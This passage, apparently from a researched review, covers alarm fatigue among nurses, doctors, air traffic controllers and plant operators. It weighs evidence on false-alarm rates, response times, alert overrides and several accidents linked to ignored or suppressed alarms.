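Lopez and colleagues conclude that separate voices promoted component-specific trust, because only the living room's rating changed significantly in the four-voice group. But if students in the one-voice group had judged all the rooms together, their trust in the other rooms should have fallen, and it rose by about 19 points. They ended up with a 44-point gap between their trust in the faulty room and in the others, compared with 18 points in the four-voice group. Their higher trust in the other rooms was also more accurate, since those rooms never failed.

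The one-voice students may have been learning how well the automation worked in the other rooms, but the researchers prefer the explanation that the failures in the living room changed how those students saw the rest of the system. A third group whose lights never failed would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The number of voices also made no reliable difference to how often students used the automation in each room. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that separate alarm sounds would make reviewers respond better to a reliable monitor, although they would identify the source.

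More experience may help reviewers judge each monitor separately, even though different shapes and voices did not, but they gain that experience slowly when the good monitor raises few flags. Someone who receives 20 flags a day from the queue in the worked example sees only two from monitor A, so she needs a working week to see ten. If she already ignores the whole queue because its pooled PPV is low, she never learns that A is usually right.

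## How do hospital staff respond to monitor alarms?

On ordinary hospital wards, nurses take about ten minutes to answer a typical monitor alarm, but they usually reach the few patients who need treatment within about a minute. Two video studies at the same children's hospital had conflicting results on whether nurses respond more slowly after a recent run of needless alarms. Much of the delay may come from nurses sensibly judging which alarms can wait, but these studies included too few emergencies to show how often that judgement is wrong.

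### How many alarms sound?

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most of these were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day. A nurse with two patients would therefore hear an alarm from one of them about every four minutes.

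Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six serious heart-rhythm problems and judged 88.8% of them false. They could check traces from seven electrocardiogram (ECG) leads, blood-pressure waves and the patient's record. For example, they counted an alarm for a stopped heart as false if the pressure wave kept pulsing. Even the true alarms seldom called for treatment. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

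The 88.8% false-alarm figure covers only the annotated alarms, which made up about 3% of the audible ones. Drew and colleagues did not check the others, such as those for low oxygen or high blood pressure, in the same way.

More recent counts are also very high. Klopfenstein and colleagues collected 13.5 million alarms from 7,163 intensive care patients at a Berlin hospital between August 2019 and June 2021, or about 1,900 per patient. The true number must be higher, since the logs were complete for only one unit. A 2026 review, *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, notes that nurses often look after several monitored patients whose alarms can sound at the same time, so they must choose which to answer first.

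Counts from different hospitals are hard to compare because some are per bed and others per unit, and they don't all include the same equipment. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an average of 350 alerts per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, and 771 in one of its intensive care units. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, recorded 426 alarms in 40 hours in a coronary care unit. That is about 11 an hour for the unit, whereas the audible alarms in San Francisco came to about eight an hour for each bed. Nearly half of the 426 came from infusion pumps, ventilators and other equipment, which a log of monitor alarms would leave out.

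### Why do published shares of false alarms vary so much?

*Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) cites false alarm rates of 15.3% and 43.6% from two studies, and a range of 85% to 99% for alarms that need no clinical intervention. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (Sowan, Staggers and colleagues, 2021) gives almost the same range, 86% to 99.5%, for false alarms alone. If all of these figures are treated as estimates of one quantity, they vary too much to show how accurate monitors are.

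Much of the variation in reported false-alarm rates comes from how studies define a false alarm. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) judged whether each alarm described the patient's condition correctly and whether it called for action. In a children's intensive care unit, 76% of 1,014 alarms about patients' conditions were correct, but only 13% called for action. The false-alarm rate for the same alarms could therefore be reported as 24%, counting only incorrect alarms, or 87%, counting all those that didn't call for action. On an ordinary ward in the same hospital, 39% of 1,431 alarms were correct and 1% called for action.

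The share of nuisance alarms (those that need no action) that a study finds also depends on which types of alarm it covers. In the intensive care unit, 39% of low-oxygen alarms needed action, compared with 1% of heart-rate alarms, even though 95% of the heart-rate alarms were correct. The gap between the unit and the ward suggests that the share also depends on how sick the patients are.

Annotators also work with different evidence. *Detecting False Alarms* describes an older study by Lawless in which intensive care staff classified 2,176 alarms as they sounded over seven days. Staff called 68% false, attributed another 26% to their own handling of the patient, and considered 5% significant because those alarms led to a change in treatment. A researcher with only a stored trace may not know that a nurse was turning the patient, but can inspect seven ECG leads, which a busy nurse has no time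 to do. Bonafide and colleagues used video, which shows both the patient and the staff, and a physician reviewed the research assistants' judgements. The team also counted an alarm as actionable if staff should have acted on it but did not, whereas the Berlin method would count it as nonactionable.

### Do recent nuisance alarms slow nurses down?

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia in 2012 and 2013, using up to six cameras in each room. When a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter, or to look in through a door or window. They compared these times with the number of nuisance alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

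| Setting | Nuisance alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 32.0 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

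In intensive care, responses were slower throughout. On the ward, the median barely changed and was lowest after 80 or more nuisance alarms, but the number of very slow responses grew. A statistical model that smooths over these differences estimated the typical ward response at 7.7 minutes in the group with the fewest nuisance alarms and 15.6 minutes in the group with the most. In both settings, the two groups with more nuisance alarms differed reliably from the lowest group but not from each other.

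A few long absences could have produced many of the slow ward responses. If a nurse is away for an hour and the monitor sounds a dozen times at the start of that hour, all twelve alarms count as slow. The researchers allowed for some nurses being generally slower than others, but this does not account for a nurse answering several alarms in a single visit.

The sample was also too small to adjust for the nurse's workload, the child's age or how ill the child was. A child who sets off 80 nuisance alarms in two hours probably differs from one who sets off ten. A slow response may come from the nurse's knowledge of one patient, such as that his sensor slips whenever he kicks. The researchers first approached nurses whose patients had many alarms, so these children were probably overrepresented. Filming may also have made nurses respond faster, although only four of the 36 said it had.

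Bonafide's group followed this with a larger study, published in 2017. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, the researchers analysed 551 hours of video from one inpatient unit, covering 100 patients and 38 nurses. This time they could account for many characteristics of the nurse, patient and alarm together. The number of recent nuisance alarms no longer predicted how quickly nurses responded, as Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports. Other factors did. The adjusted median response was 10.4 minutes, and it varied as follows:

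| Faster responses | Minutes | Slower responses | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 | Nurse has two or more | 10.6 |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse has a year or more | 8.8 |
| Child has complex medical needs | 5.3 | General paediatric patient | 11.1 |
| An earlier alarm needed intervention | 5.5 | No earlier alarm did | 10.7 |
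| No family at the bedside | 6.3 | Family present | 11.7 |
| Second hour of the shift | 6.1 | Eighth hour of the shift | 14.1 |

The 2017 study provides better evidence about ordinary wards because it used more video and adjusted for the most obvious confounders. But it did not include intensive care, where the earlier association was clearest.

It also tested only part of what people mean by alarm fatigue. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) gives a total of 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 were critical. With so few real problems, a nurse who has just heard ten alarms has as much reason to expect the next to be unimportant as one who has heard 80. The comparison therefore shows whether frequent alarms make nurses less responsive over two hours, but not how they would respond if half of the alarms were real.

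The researchers suggest that long-term exposure to alarms may matter more than exposure in the previous two hours. New nurses' quicker responses fit that idea, but they also fit the simpler explanation that new nurses cannot yet tell which alarms are harmless. The study also compared different nurses at one time instead of following the same nurses as they gained experience.

### Critical alarms in private rooms

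Nurses in units with private rooms usually can't see the patient when an alarm sounds. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, studied such a unit for premature and sick newborns in the Netherlands. A camera photographed the door of each infant's room every five seconds. The researchers chose ten infants likely to set off many alarms, who produced 5,967 critical alarms over 2,369 hours. All critical alarms also went to handheld devices the nurses carried.

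A nurse was already in the room for about a third of the alarms. When no nurse was there, one entered within 90 seconds only 26% of the time. In most cases, though, the alarm would have stopped before anyone could reach the infant. The median low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds and the median slow-heartbeat alarm six, while nurses who responded took a median of 55 seconds to arrive.

Short alarms can still indicate harmful episodes. The monitor sounded a low-oxygen alarm only after the reading had stayed below the limit for ten seconds, so the episode lasted longer than the alarm. Joshi and colleagues note that such episodes often come in clusters, and that low oxygen for more than a minute has been linked to later disability and death in very premature infants.

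The nurses were selective about which alarms to answer. Compared with low-oxygen alarms, the odds of a response were 1.47 times as high for slow-heartbeat alarms and 0.35 times as high for ventilator alarms. If nurses answered 26% of low-oxygen alarms, they would answer about 34% of slow-heartbeat alarms and 11% of ventilator alarms. The odds of a response rose by 15% with each additional 20 seconds of alarm.

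Differences between infants explained another 30% of the variation in response. Nurses were less likely to respond to infants with a chronic lung disease, who often have brief drops in oxygen, and more likely to respond to those with acute conditions such as sepsis. The number of alarms did not reliably predict how often nurses responded. The infant with the most alarms, 1,573, had by far the lowest odds of a response, as alarm fatigue would predict, but the infant with the second-highest number, 1,284, had better odds than four of the others, including one with only 75 alarms. Ten infants are too few to separate the effect of the number of alarms from that of the illness.

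Joshi and colleagues also gave the unit's nurses a questionnaire, which 56 of 62 completed. Most considered critical alarms clinically relevant, but only 23% said they went to the room immediately. The nurses looked first at the handheld device, often checked the heart or oxygen trace on another screen, and took the infant's history into account. The camera could not record any of this, so a nurse who studied the trace and decided the infant was recovering looked the same on video as one who ignored the alarm.

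Many of the Dutch nurses said in the questionnaire that they responded faster when parents were in the room, but the videos showed that the Philadelphia nurses took nearly twice as long to respond when family was present. Perhaps the Philadelphia nurses expected parents to call for help if something was wrong. The results may conflict because the hospitals and patients differed, or because nurses do not know how parents affect their response times.

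### Is selective response fatigue or good judgement?

Nurses respond faster to dangerous alarms than to harmless ones, which suggests they have not simply become deaf to alarms. In the 2017 study, they reached patients with critical alarms in about a minute on average, and they responded faster to children whose earlier alarms had required treatment. Healio quotes the researchers' explanation that nurses rely on intuition and rules of thumb to judge whether an alarm is serious.

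Lu and colleagues interviewed 15 intensive care nurses in Taiwan, who said they rushed to red alarms, widened the limits for stable patients and learned to tell which bed an alarm came from. One said she might leave an alarm that kept going off and adjust its limits afterwards. If it still sounded, she took that as a sign that something might be wrong. This is a reasonable way to tell a badly set limit from a sick patient, but it delays help if the first alarms were real.

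Response times grew by about 15% with each hour of a shift. This looks more like tiredness, since there is no obvious reason for alarms to become less serious later in the shift. But nurses also get to know their patients better as the shift goes on, and may learn which alarms they can safely leave.

A slow response may also have little to do with attention or judgement. Nurses with one patient responded about three times as fast as those with two or more, who might be with another patient when an alarm sounded. The Dutch nurses reported responding more slowly while preparing medicines or caring for another infant. They also found not knowing whether a colleague had gone instead stressful. Some nurses may not know how to stop a false alarm at its source. In a simulation run by Sowan and colleagues, half of the 30 intensive care nurses could not troubleshoot a false ECG alarm.

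If staff judge alarms well, few of their delays should be dangerous. HealthDay reports that slow responses put none of the 100 children in danger, which is somewhat reassuring. However, finding no harm among 100 patients is compatible with a true risk of up to about 3%, and there were only 50 critical alarms. A rule of thumb that works in 49 emergencies out of 50 would look excellent in a study this small but fail regularly across a large hospital.

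### Felt fatigue and measured response

Most surveys of alarm fatigue ask nurses how they feel. For example, Lewandowska, Mędrzycka-Dąbrowska and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 400 nurses in Poland for *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* (2023). Surveys can reach many more people than video, which Joshi and colleagues say has cost more than $300 per hour to record and analyse. Nurses' feelings also matter in their own right, since constant noise can make a job miserable even if patients come to no harm.

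But how fatigued nurses say they feel is a poor measure of how they respond to alarms. The Dutch nurses did not think they received more alarms than they could handle, yet they went to the room within 90 seconds for only about a quarter of the critical alarms that sounded when they were not already there. Their questionnaire answers suggest little fatigue, even though the video alone might suggest a great deal. A nurse elsewhere might find alarms exhausting because she gets up to answer every one.

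Klopfenstein and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no intervention study had yet used the Charité questionnaire on alarm fatigue, and that it was unknown whether reducing nuisance alarms lessens alarm fatigue or improves response. A study that filmed nurses and gave them the questionnaire before and after such a reduction would help answer both questions.

### Fewer alarms in a simulator

Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, directly tested the effect of removing alarms. Ten registered nurses and 20 nursing assistants looked after three mannequins, one of them connected to a monitor. Half worked with the monitor's default settings, which produced 18 alarms. The other half had settings adjusted to the patient's condition, which produced 11. Everyone also had other jobs, such as phoning the pharmacy and entering blood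 results.

Participants addressed 68.9% of alarms under the default settings and 86.7% under the adjusted ones. The share they handled incorrectly fell from 9.5% to 2.6%. They also rated their workload lower on a standard scale, at 52.4 instead of 57.6.

The higher response rate does not necessarily mean that patients were safer. The researchers removed seven alarms, all nonactionable, and kept the same eight actionable alarms in both conditions. On average, participants answered 12.4 of the 18 default alarms and 9.5 of the 11 adjusted ones. If everyone answered all eight actionable alarms, the default group also answered 4.4 of its ten nonactionable alarms (44%) and the adjusted group 1.5 of its three (50%). The whole improvement could have come from removing alarms that people were right to skip. The published response rates combine the two kinds of alarm, so they don't show whether participants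 answered more of the actionable ones.

The link between workload and response is similarly uncertain. Across all 30 participants, those who reported a higher workload answered a smaller share of alarms (correlation −0.54). But the default settings both raised workload and lowered the response rate, so a correlation would appear in the combined group even if workload had no effect within either condition. The drop in errors is more encouraging, because it suggests that people took more care with the alarms they answered.

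### Alerts about prescriptions

A doctor who orders a drug on a computer may see a warning that it could interact with another medicine or that the patient is allergic to it. She usually has to accept the warning or override it before continuing. This makes her response much easier to record than a nurse's response to a bedside alarm, but the record does not show whether she read the warning. In the clinic study by Ancker and colleagues, clinicians overrode almost all drug warnings but still accepted a fair proportion of reminders about vaccines and screening.

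An override can be the right decision. The patient may have taken the two drugs together for years, or the "allergy" may be an upset stomach recorded long ago. To find out how often doctors are right to override, researchers have to check each override against the patient's record.

Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied how doctors responded to about 157,000 alerts on outpatient prescriptions. Doctors overrode about 53% of the alerts, and reviewers considered about 53% of the overrides they examined appropriate. On those figures, doctors wrongly dismissed roughly a quarter of all alerts. The results differed greatly by type of alert. Reviewers agreed with 92% of overrides of allergy warnings but only 12% of overrides of advice to adjust a prescription for patients with poor kidney function. A hospital that tried to lower its overall override rate might therefore pressure doctors to accept useless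 allergy warnings.

In intensive care, Wong and colleagues (2018) judged about 82% of overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed about 17 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and about three of every 100 appropriate ones. This suggests that the reviewers could distinguish riskier overrides from safer ones, although a reviewer who can see how the patient fared may be more likely to call an override a mistake.

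A high override rate alone is not enough to conclude that doctors have stopped paying attention. The kidney warnings are more worrying because doctors mostly dismissed advice that reviewers thought they should have followed. But alert fatigue was not necessarily the cause, since a doctor may have read the warning carefully and disagreed with it.

### Deaths linked to alarms

In 2010, a patient died at a well-known American hospital after the monitor sounded several alarms for a low heart rate. None of the staff on duty remembered hearing them. Drew and colleagues quote the federal investigators, who took this as a sign of alarm fatigue and concluded that the fatigue had contributed to the death. The case brought the problem to public attention, but the staff may not have remembered the alarms because they were too far away to hear them.

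The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received 98 reports of serious alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which involved a death. Bonafide and colleagues note that it named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had 566 reports of alarm-related deaths in its database for January 2005 to June 2010, a figure that many researchers cite, including Shanmugham and colleagues.

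Neither total shows how many people die because staff ignore alarms. Hospitals report to the Joint Commission voluntarily, and they may not report a death if nobody realises that an alarm went unanswered. The FDA's database combines voluntary reports with mandatory ones from manufacturers and hospitals, and a report does not establish that the device or the response to it caused the death. "Alarm-related" also covers problems other than fatigue. The Joint Commission's cases included alarms that staff had switched off, alarms with the wrong settings and alarms that people could not hear from where they were working.

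To estimate the risk, researchers would also need to know how many patients had an alarm for a dangerous condition and how many of those received help in time. Without those figures, a rise in reports could mean that more patients are dying, that hospitals are monitoring more patients, or that publicity has made staff more likely to report. The totals also leave out patients whom an alarm saved, so researchers cannot use them to tell whether a hospital with fewer alarms would have fewer deaths.

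## How do controllers of aircraft, trains and plants respond?

The clearest field evidence against a cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. At five American control centres, a larger share of false alerts was not associated with more missed or delayed responses to true ones, and controllers often acted before the alert appeared. They could see the traffic themselves, so many alerts gave them no new information. Operators of railways and refineries cannot watch their equipment as directly. Some have faced thousands of alarms a week, or hundreds within minutes. Accidents followed, but unanswered alarms were at most one of several causes.

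### Conflict alerts at five centres

An en-route controller directs aircraft between airports, using a screen that shows each one's position and altitude. A computer projects the flight paths and raises a conflict alert if two aircraft are about to come closer together than the rules allow (a loss of separation). *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2021) describes the alert in the American en-route system as a silent, blinking signal on the screen.

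Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how long the response took and whether a loss of separation occurred. They found that 47% of the alerts were false, but facilities with a higher share of false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones, or more losses of separation. Their journal article, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, reports 495 alerts, 45% of them false. The two papers evidently report the same research, so they count as one result.

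This is probably because controllers look for conflicts all the time. In the chemical-plant experiments, students who could inspect a container kept responding to alarms that were usually wrong. Controllers can check even more easily because they are already watching the aircraft when the alert appears, so checking a false alert may take only a glance.

The study does not show that controllers would respond equally well if a much smaller share of alerts were true. More than half of the alerts in the study were true, and people in Getty and colleagues' experiment still responded quickly when only 39% of warnings were true. Many nurses and security analysts work with alerts that are true far less often.

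Five centres are also very few for this comparison, because a correlation across five points has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. A moderate cry-wolf effect could easily go undetected. The centres may also have differed in other ways, such as how busy their airspace was.

### Alerts that drew no response

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, commissioned a study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. The study, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), compared computer records with voice recordings for 785 alerts. These included conflict alerts as well as low-altitude warnings, which alert controllers to an aircraft that is too close to the ground or soon will be. The researchers counted a response if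 the controller spoke to a pilot or another controller about the situation.

| Alert | Type of facility | Alerts | No response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | En route | 231 | 62% |
| Conflict | Near airports | 376 | 44% |
| Low altitude | En route | 46 | 91% |
| Low altitude | Near airports | 132 | 61% |

Altogether, 433 alerts (55%) drew no response. Neither these nor any others in the larger sample of 2,053 alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's failure to keep aircraft safely separated. The true error rate could still be as high as about one in 700 alerts, which would matter in a national system.

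Many of the unanswered alerts did not need a response. About half of the aircraft in en-route conflict alerts were on military, training or similar flights, which often have prior arrangements to fly close together. Other alerts ended too quickly for a response to make a difference. A controller and pilot need at least 20 seconds to recognise a problem, discuss it and change the aircraft's path, but 31% of en-route conflict alerts lasted 12 seconds or less. In these short alerts, either the conflict had resolved itself or the controller had already dealt with it. In some of the remaining cases, the controller may not have noticed the alert, and silence on a recording is not enough to rule that out.

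When controllers responded to a conflict, they did so before the alert for 67% of the aircraft involved. When the alert came first, controllers typically took 78 seconds to mention the other aircraft to the pilot and 88 seconds to give an instruction such as a turn. Allendoerfer and colleagues think controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed. A slow response in these records is therefore weak evidence of inattention.

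The recordings also show that studies using only radar can miss controllers' responses. Of the aircraft that received a response to a conflict alert, more than 90% got a spoken advisory or warning, but only about a third got an instruction to change course, height or speed. An advisory that leaves the flight path unchanged would look like no response on radar. The five-centre study may therefore have missed some responses, although this would bias its comparison only if controllers at some centres relied on advisories more than those at other centres.

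### How many of the alerts were useless?

Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that as many as 87% of en-route conflict alerts were unnecessary. They appear to have added the alerts that drew no response to those where the controller had acted first:

62% + (67% of 38%) ≈ 87%.

The same calculation gives 81% near airports. These are upper estimates, because an alert can be useful even after the controller has spoken to the pilot. Controllers followed up on an earlier advisory for 133 aircraft, for example by asking whether the pilot could now see the other aircraft. In 56 of those cases, the first follow-up came after the alert, so the alert may have prompted it.

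The FAA study warns that so many nuisance alerts could desensitise controllers, but it did not measure whether they had. It relies on research from other fields, including a finding that people perform better with no alerting system than with one that is less than 70% reliable. It compares that threshold with its own finding that more than 80% of alerts were unnecessary. The two percentages are not comparable, because reliability usually also counts the times a system correctly stays silent. Counting those times, the hypothetical monitor described earlier was 99.9% reliable, though nearly all of its flags were false.

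Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) report the same percentages in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, and Ruskin and colleagues cite them again. The figures in all these publications seem to come from one set of recordings.

Ruskin and colleagues explain why a correct alert can still be useless. Controllers cannot record in the computer that they have seen and solved a conflict, and the computer does not always have data on what the pilots intend. For example, two aircraft on curved approaches to parallel runways may briefly fly towards each other, and the computer raises an alert because it has no data showing that both will turn.

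Sometimes the staff know what is wrong with an alarm. In one of the FAA's recordings, a pilot asked why he got low-altitude alerts when he flew the approach as published. The controller replied that the warning heights were wrong and that he did not know whether anyone would ever fix them, but that he still had to pass the warnings on.

### When nearly every alert is false

A West African air traffic system provides a much harsher test than the five American centres. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li reviewed all 315 short-term conflict alerts that the system raised between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers judged only two of them valid, so 99.4% were false, although the paper gives the figure as 99.9% in one place and 99.99% in another.

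Most of the false alerts involved a single aircraft. The system combines radar with position reports that the aircraft broadcasts, and when the two disagreed it could show one aircraft as two. It then warned that the aircraft was about to collide with its duplicate, which happened 229 times. Another 29 alerts involved two false positions and no real aircraft.

In the remaining 55 false alerts, two real aircraft were safely separated. Diack and colleagues attribute these partly to controllers closing an aircraft's flight record just before it left their airspace, probably to reduce the number of flights they had to manage. The controllers knew this could set off an alert, but apparently accepted an occasional false one in exchange for a shorter list of flights.

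Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said the false alerts increased their workload, and ten said the alerts made it harder to keep track of the traffic. When asked how they usually responded, 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many.

Yet the whole airspace had slightly less than one alert a day, which is too few for sheer repetition to be a convincing explanation unless the alerts came in bursts during busy periods. A better explanation is that controllers had learned that the alerts were almost never true. But nearly three-quarters of the controllers said they still looked at each alert, which would be easy at that rate.

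These answers may not match what the controllers did, and the survey gave them only two responses to choose from. No incident followed any of the 315 alerts, but two valid alerts in 11 months are too few to show how reliably controllers would respond to a real one. The controllers also had more accurate tools that warned of possible conflicts earlier, so they did not depend on the bad alerts.

Real conflicts are scarce, but researchers can stage as many as they need in a simulator. Ruskin and colleagues cite an experiment by Rovira and Parasuraman (2010) on imperfect automation in air traffic control, in which both false alarms and misses harmed performance. They also cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Rein and colleagues, which found that alerts improved performance when they were more than about 67% reliable but cautioned that no single threshold would suit every job. A controller with a clear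 view of the traffic can probably tolerate less reliable alerts than someone who has no other information.

### Judging alarms after an accident

After an accident, investigators often find an alarm that someone should have acted on, but they already know which alarm to look for. This can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. To judge the operator fairly, investigators need to know what else was sounding at the time and whether the important alarm looked any different. Even if it did, a response might have come too late or failed to prevent the accident.

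### The Washington Metro collision

On 22 June 2009, a Metro train in Washington ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the causes in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

Metro's automatic control system kept trains apart by detecting which sections of track were occupied. In each section, called a track circuit, a transmitter sent an electrical signal along the rails to a receiver at the other end. When a train was present, its wheels diverted the signal, and the receiver got too little of it. At Fort Totten, faulty equipment leaked a stray signal that looked like the real one, so the system treated the track under the stopped train as empty.

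Track circuits had been setting off alarms at the control centre for some time. Each week, about 5,000 alarms indicated that a circuit was detecting a train that was not there, and about 3,000 indicated that a circuit seemed to be failing to detect a train, an average of one alarm every 76 seconds. About 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits caused most of the alarms.

Metro classed these alarms as minor because there were so many. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. Tyson (2010) reported in the *Washington Post* that staff at the control centre were not acknowledging the alarms. Metro had designed the system so that they did not have to, so their inaction may not have been alarm fatigue.

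The software could also hide a real train without any alarm. Faulty circuits often created "ghost" trains on the controllers' screens. To remove them, the software deleted any train whose track had appeared empty for 30 seconds, which happened more than 1,000 times a week. A real train standing entirely on a faulty circuit could disappear in the same way.

Metro had better chances to prevent the collision in the days before it. The circuit had been failing since 17 June, when workers replaced one of its components. According to Tyson, two crews visited the site in the following five days and would have found the fault if they had used the proper test. Metro had developed such a test after a near-collision in 2005 but had not adopted it widely. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reports that managers gave faults in the train control system a low priority.

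The alarms might have helped during those five days, even if they could not have stopped the train in its last minute. If the worst 100 circuits produced 90% of the alarms, each would average 72 a week, while the other 2,900 would each average about one every four weeks. A circuit that suddenly began to miss trains could stand out in a weekly count, though a single alarm from it would look like thousands of others.

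Many of the alarms correctly indicated that a circuit was giving wrong information. They were nuisance alarms only because Metro had decided that such faults were usually harmless, a decision about maintenance as much as about the controllers' attention.

### The Milford Haven explosion

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 followed about five hours of trouble that began with a lightning storm. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up in a vessel until it overflowed into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. A pipe there broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons.

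In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, a rate described as an alarm flood. If they had divided the work equally, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, understand it and act.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several failings. The others include poor maintenance, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had properly assessed, and screens that gave operators no overview of the process. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

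The operators had therefore been working with misleading information for hours before the final flood of alarms. Fewer alarms might have helped them notice the overflowing liquid, but they would also have needed to realise that the valve indicator was wrong or decide to shut down the unit. The emergency itself also partly caused the flood of alarms, because one fault in a plant can disturb many temperatures, pressures and flows at once.

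Milford Haven illustrates overload more than a cry-wolf effect. Even if every alarm had been correct and the operators had trusted them all, they would not have had time to respond. An investigator with several weeks to read the same 275 alarms can easily pick out the ones that mattered.

### Korean Air Flight 801

Korean Air Flight 801 crashed into a hill on its approach to Guam on 6 August 1997, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The airport's controllers had a low-altitude warning system that might have alerted them, but the FAA had disabled it within 54 nautical miles of the radar because it produced too many nuisance warnings.

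The NTSB concluded in its report on the crash that a working system would have warned the controller about a minute before impact, early enough to alert the crew. It found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to monitor him effectively. It listed the inhibited system, the captain's fatigue and the airline's training as contributing factors.

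The controller received no warning because nuisance warnings had earlier led the FAA to switch off the system. This was a more drastic response than any individual's reluctance to check alerts, since a controller who doubts an alert can still look at it if something seems unusual, but she never sees an inhibited one.

Leaving the warnings on would also have carried a risk, even though the crash makes the decision to inhibit them look obviously wrong. Every nuisance warning takes a controller's attention from other aircraft, and nobody investigates the small delays that result. Allendoerfer and colleagues note that the NTSB recommended in 2000 that the FAA reduce the areas in which it suppressed low-altitude warnings, but they argue that where nuisance alerts are common, failing to suppress them may be the greater risk. They also found that controllers and supervisors were reluctant to suppress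 alerts for fear of being blamed if something went wrong.

### How many alarms can one operator handle?

Plant designers commonly use limits from two guides. EEMUA 191 comes from a British-based association of industrial companies, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, and ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation in the United States. The main limits for one operator are:

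| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 1 (about 150 a day) | Very likely acceptable |
| Normal running | 2 (about 300 a day) | About the most that is manageable |
| Normal running | More than 10 | Very likely unacceptable |
| After a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
| After a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| After a major upset | More than 100 | Excessive |

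The operators at Milford Haven each received about 125 alarms per ten minutes, assuming they shared them equally. In Washington, track-circuit alarms alone came to about 1,140 a day. Metro would have needed about eight controllers on duty at all times to reduce the load to 150 alarms a day each, or four to reduce it to the upper limit of 300.

The limits rest mainly on industry experience and operators' judgements of what they can manage. An HSE-funded survey of alarm systems in chemical and power plants, published in 1998, informed the first edition of EEMUA 191 a year later. Experience and judgement are a sensible basis for a rule of thumb, but they don't show how many important alarms operators miss at each alarm rate. Operators' sense of how well they are coping may differ from how well they respond, as with nurses who fill in questionnaires about alarm fatigue.

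Simple arithmetic gives the limits some support. Suppose each alarm takes three minutes to handle and alarms arrive at random:

| Average rate | Share of the operator's time needed | Chance that another alarm arrives before she finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 minutes | 30% | 26% |
| 1 in 5 minutes | 60% | 45% |
| 1 in 2 minutes | 150% | 78% |
| 1 a minute | 300% | 95% |

An operator who gets one alarm every five minutes still has time for other work, though alarms often overlap. She falls further behind if they come every two minutes. But if each alarm took only 30 seconds, even one a minute would take up just half of her time. The right limit therefore depends heavily on how long a response takes, so no single figure can suit every plant.

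In the chemical-plant study, the students with the most reliable alarms answered nearly all of them at about four a minute, a rate that is very likely unacceptable under EEMUA 191. But they only had to click, and they did so for less than an hour. A plant operator may face the same rate for a 12-hour shift.

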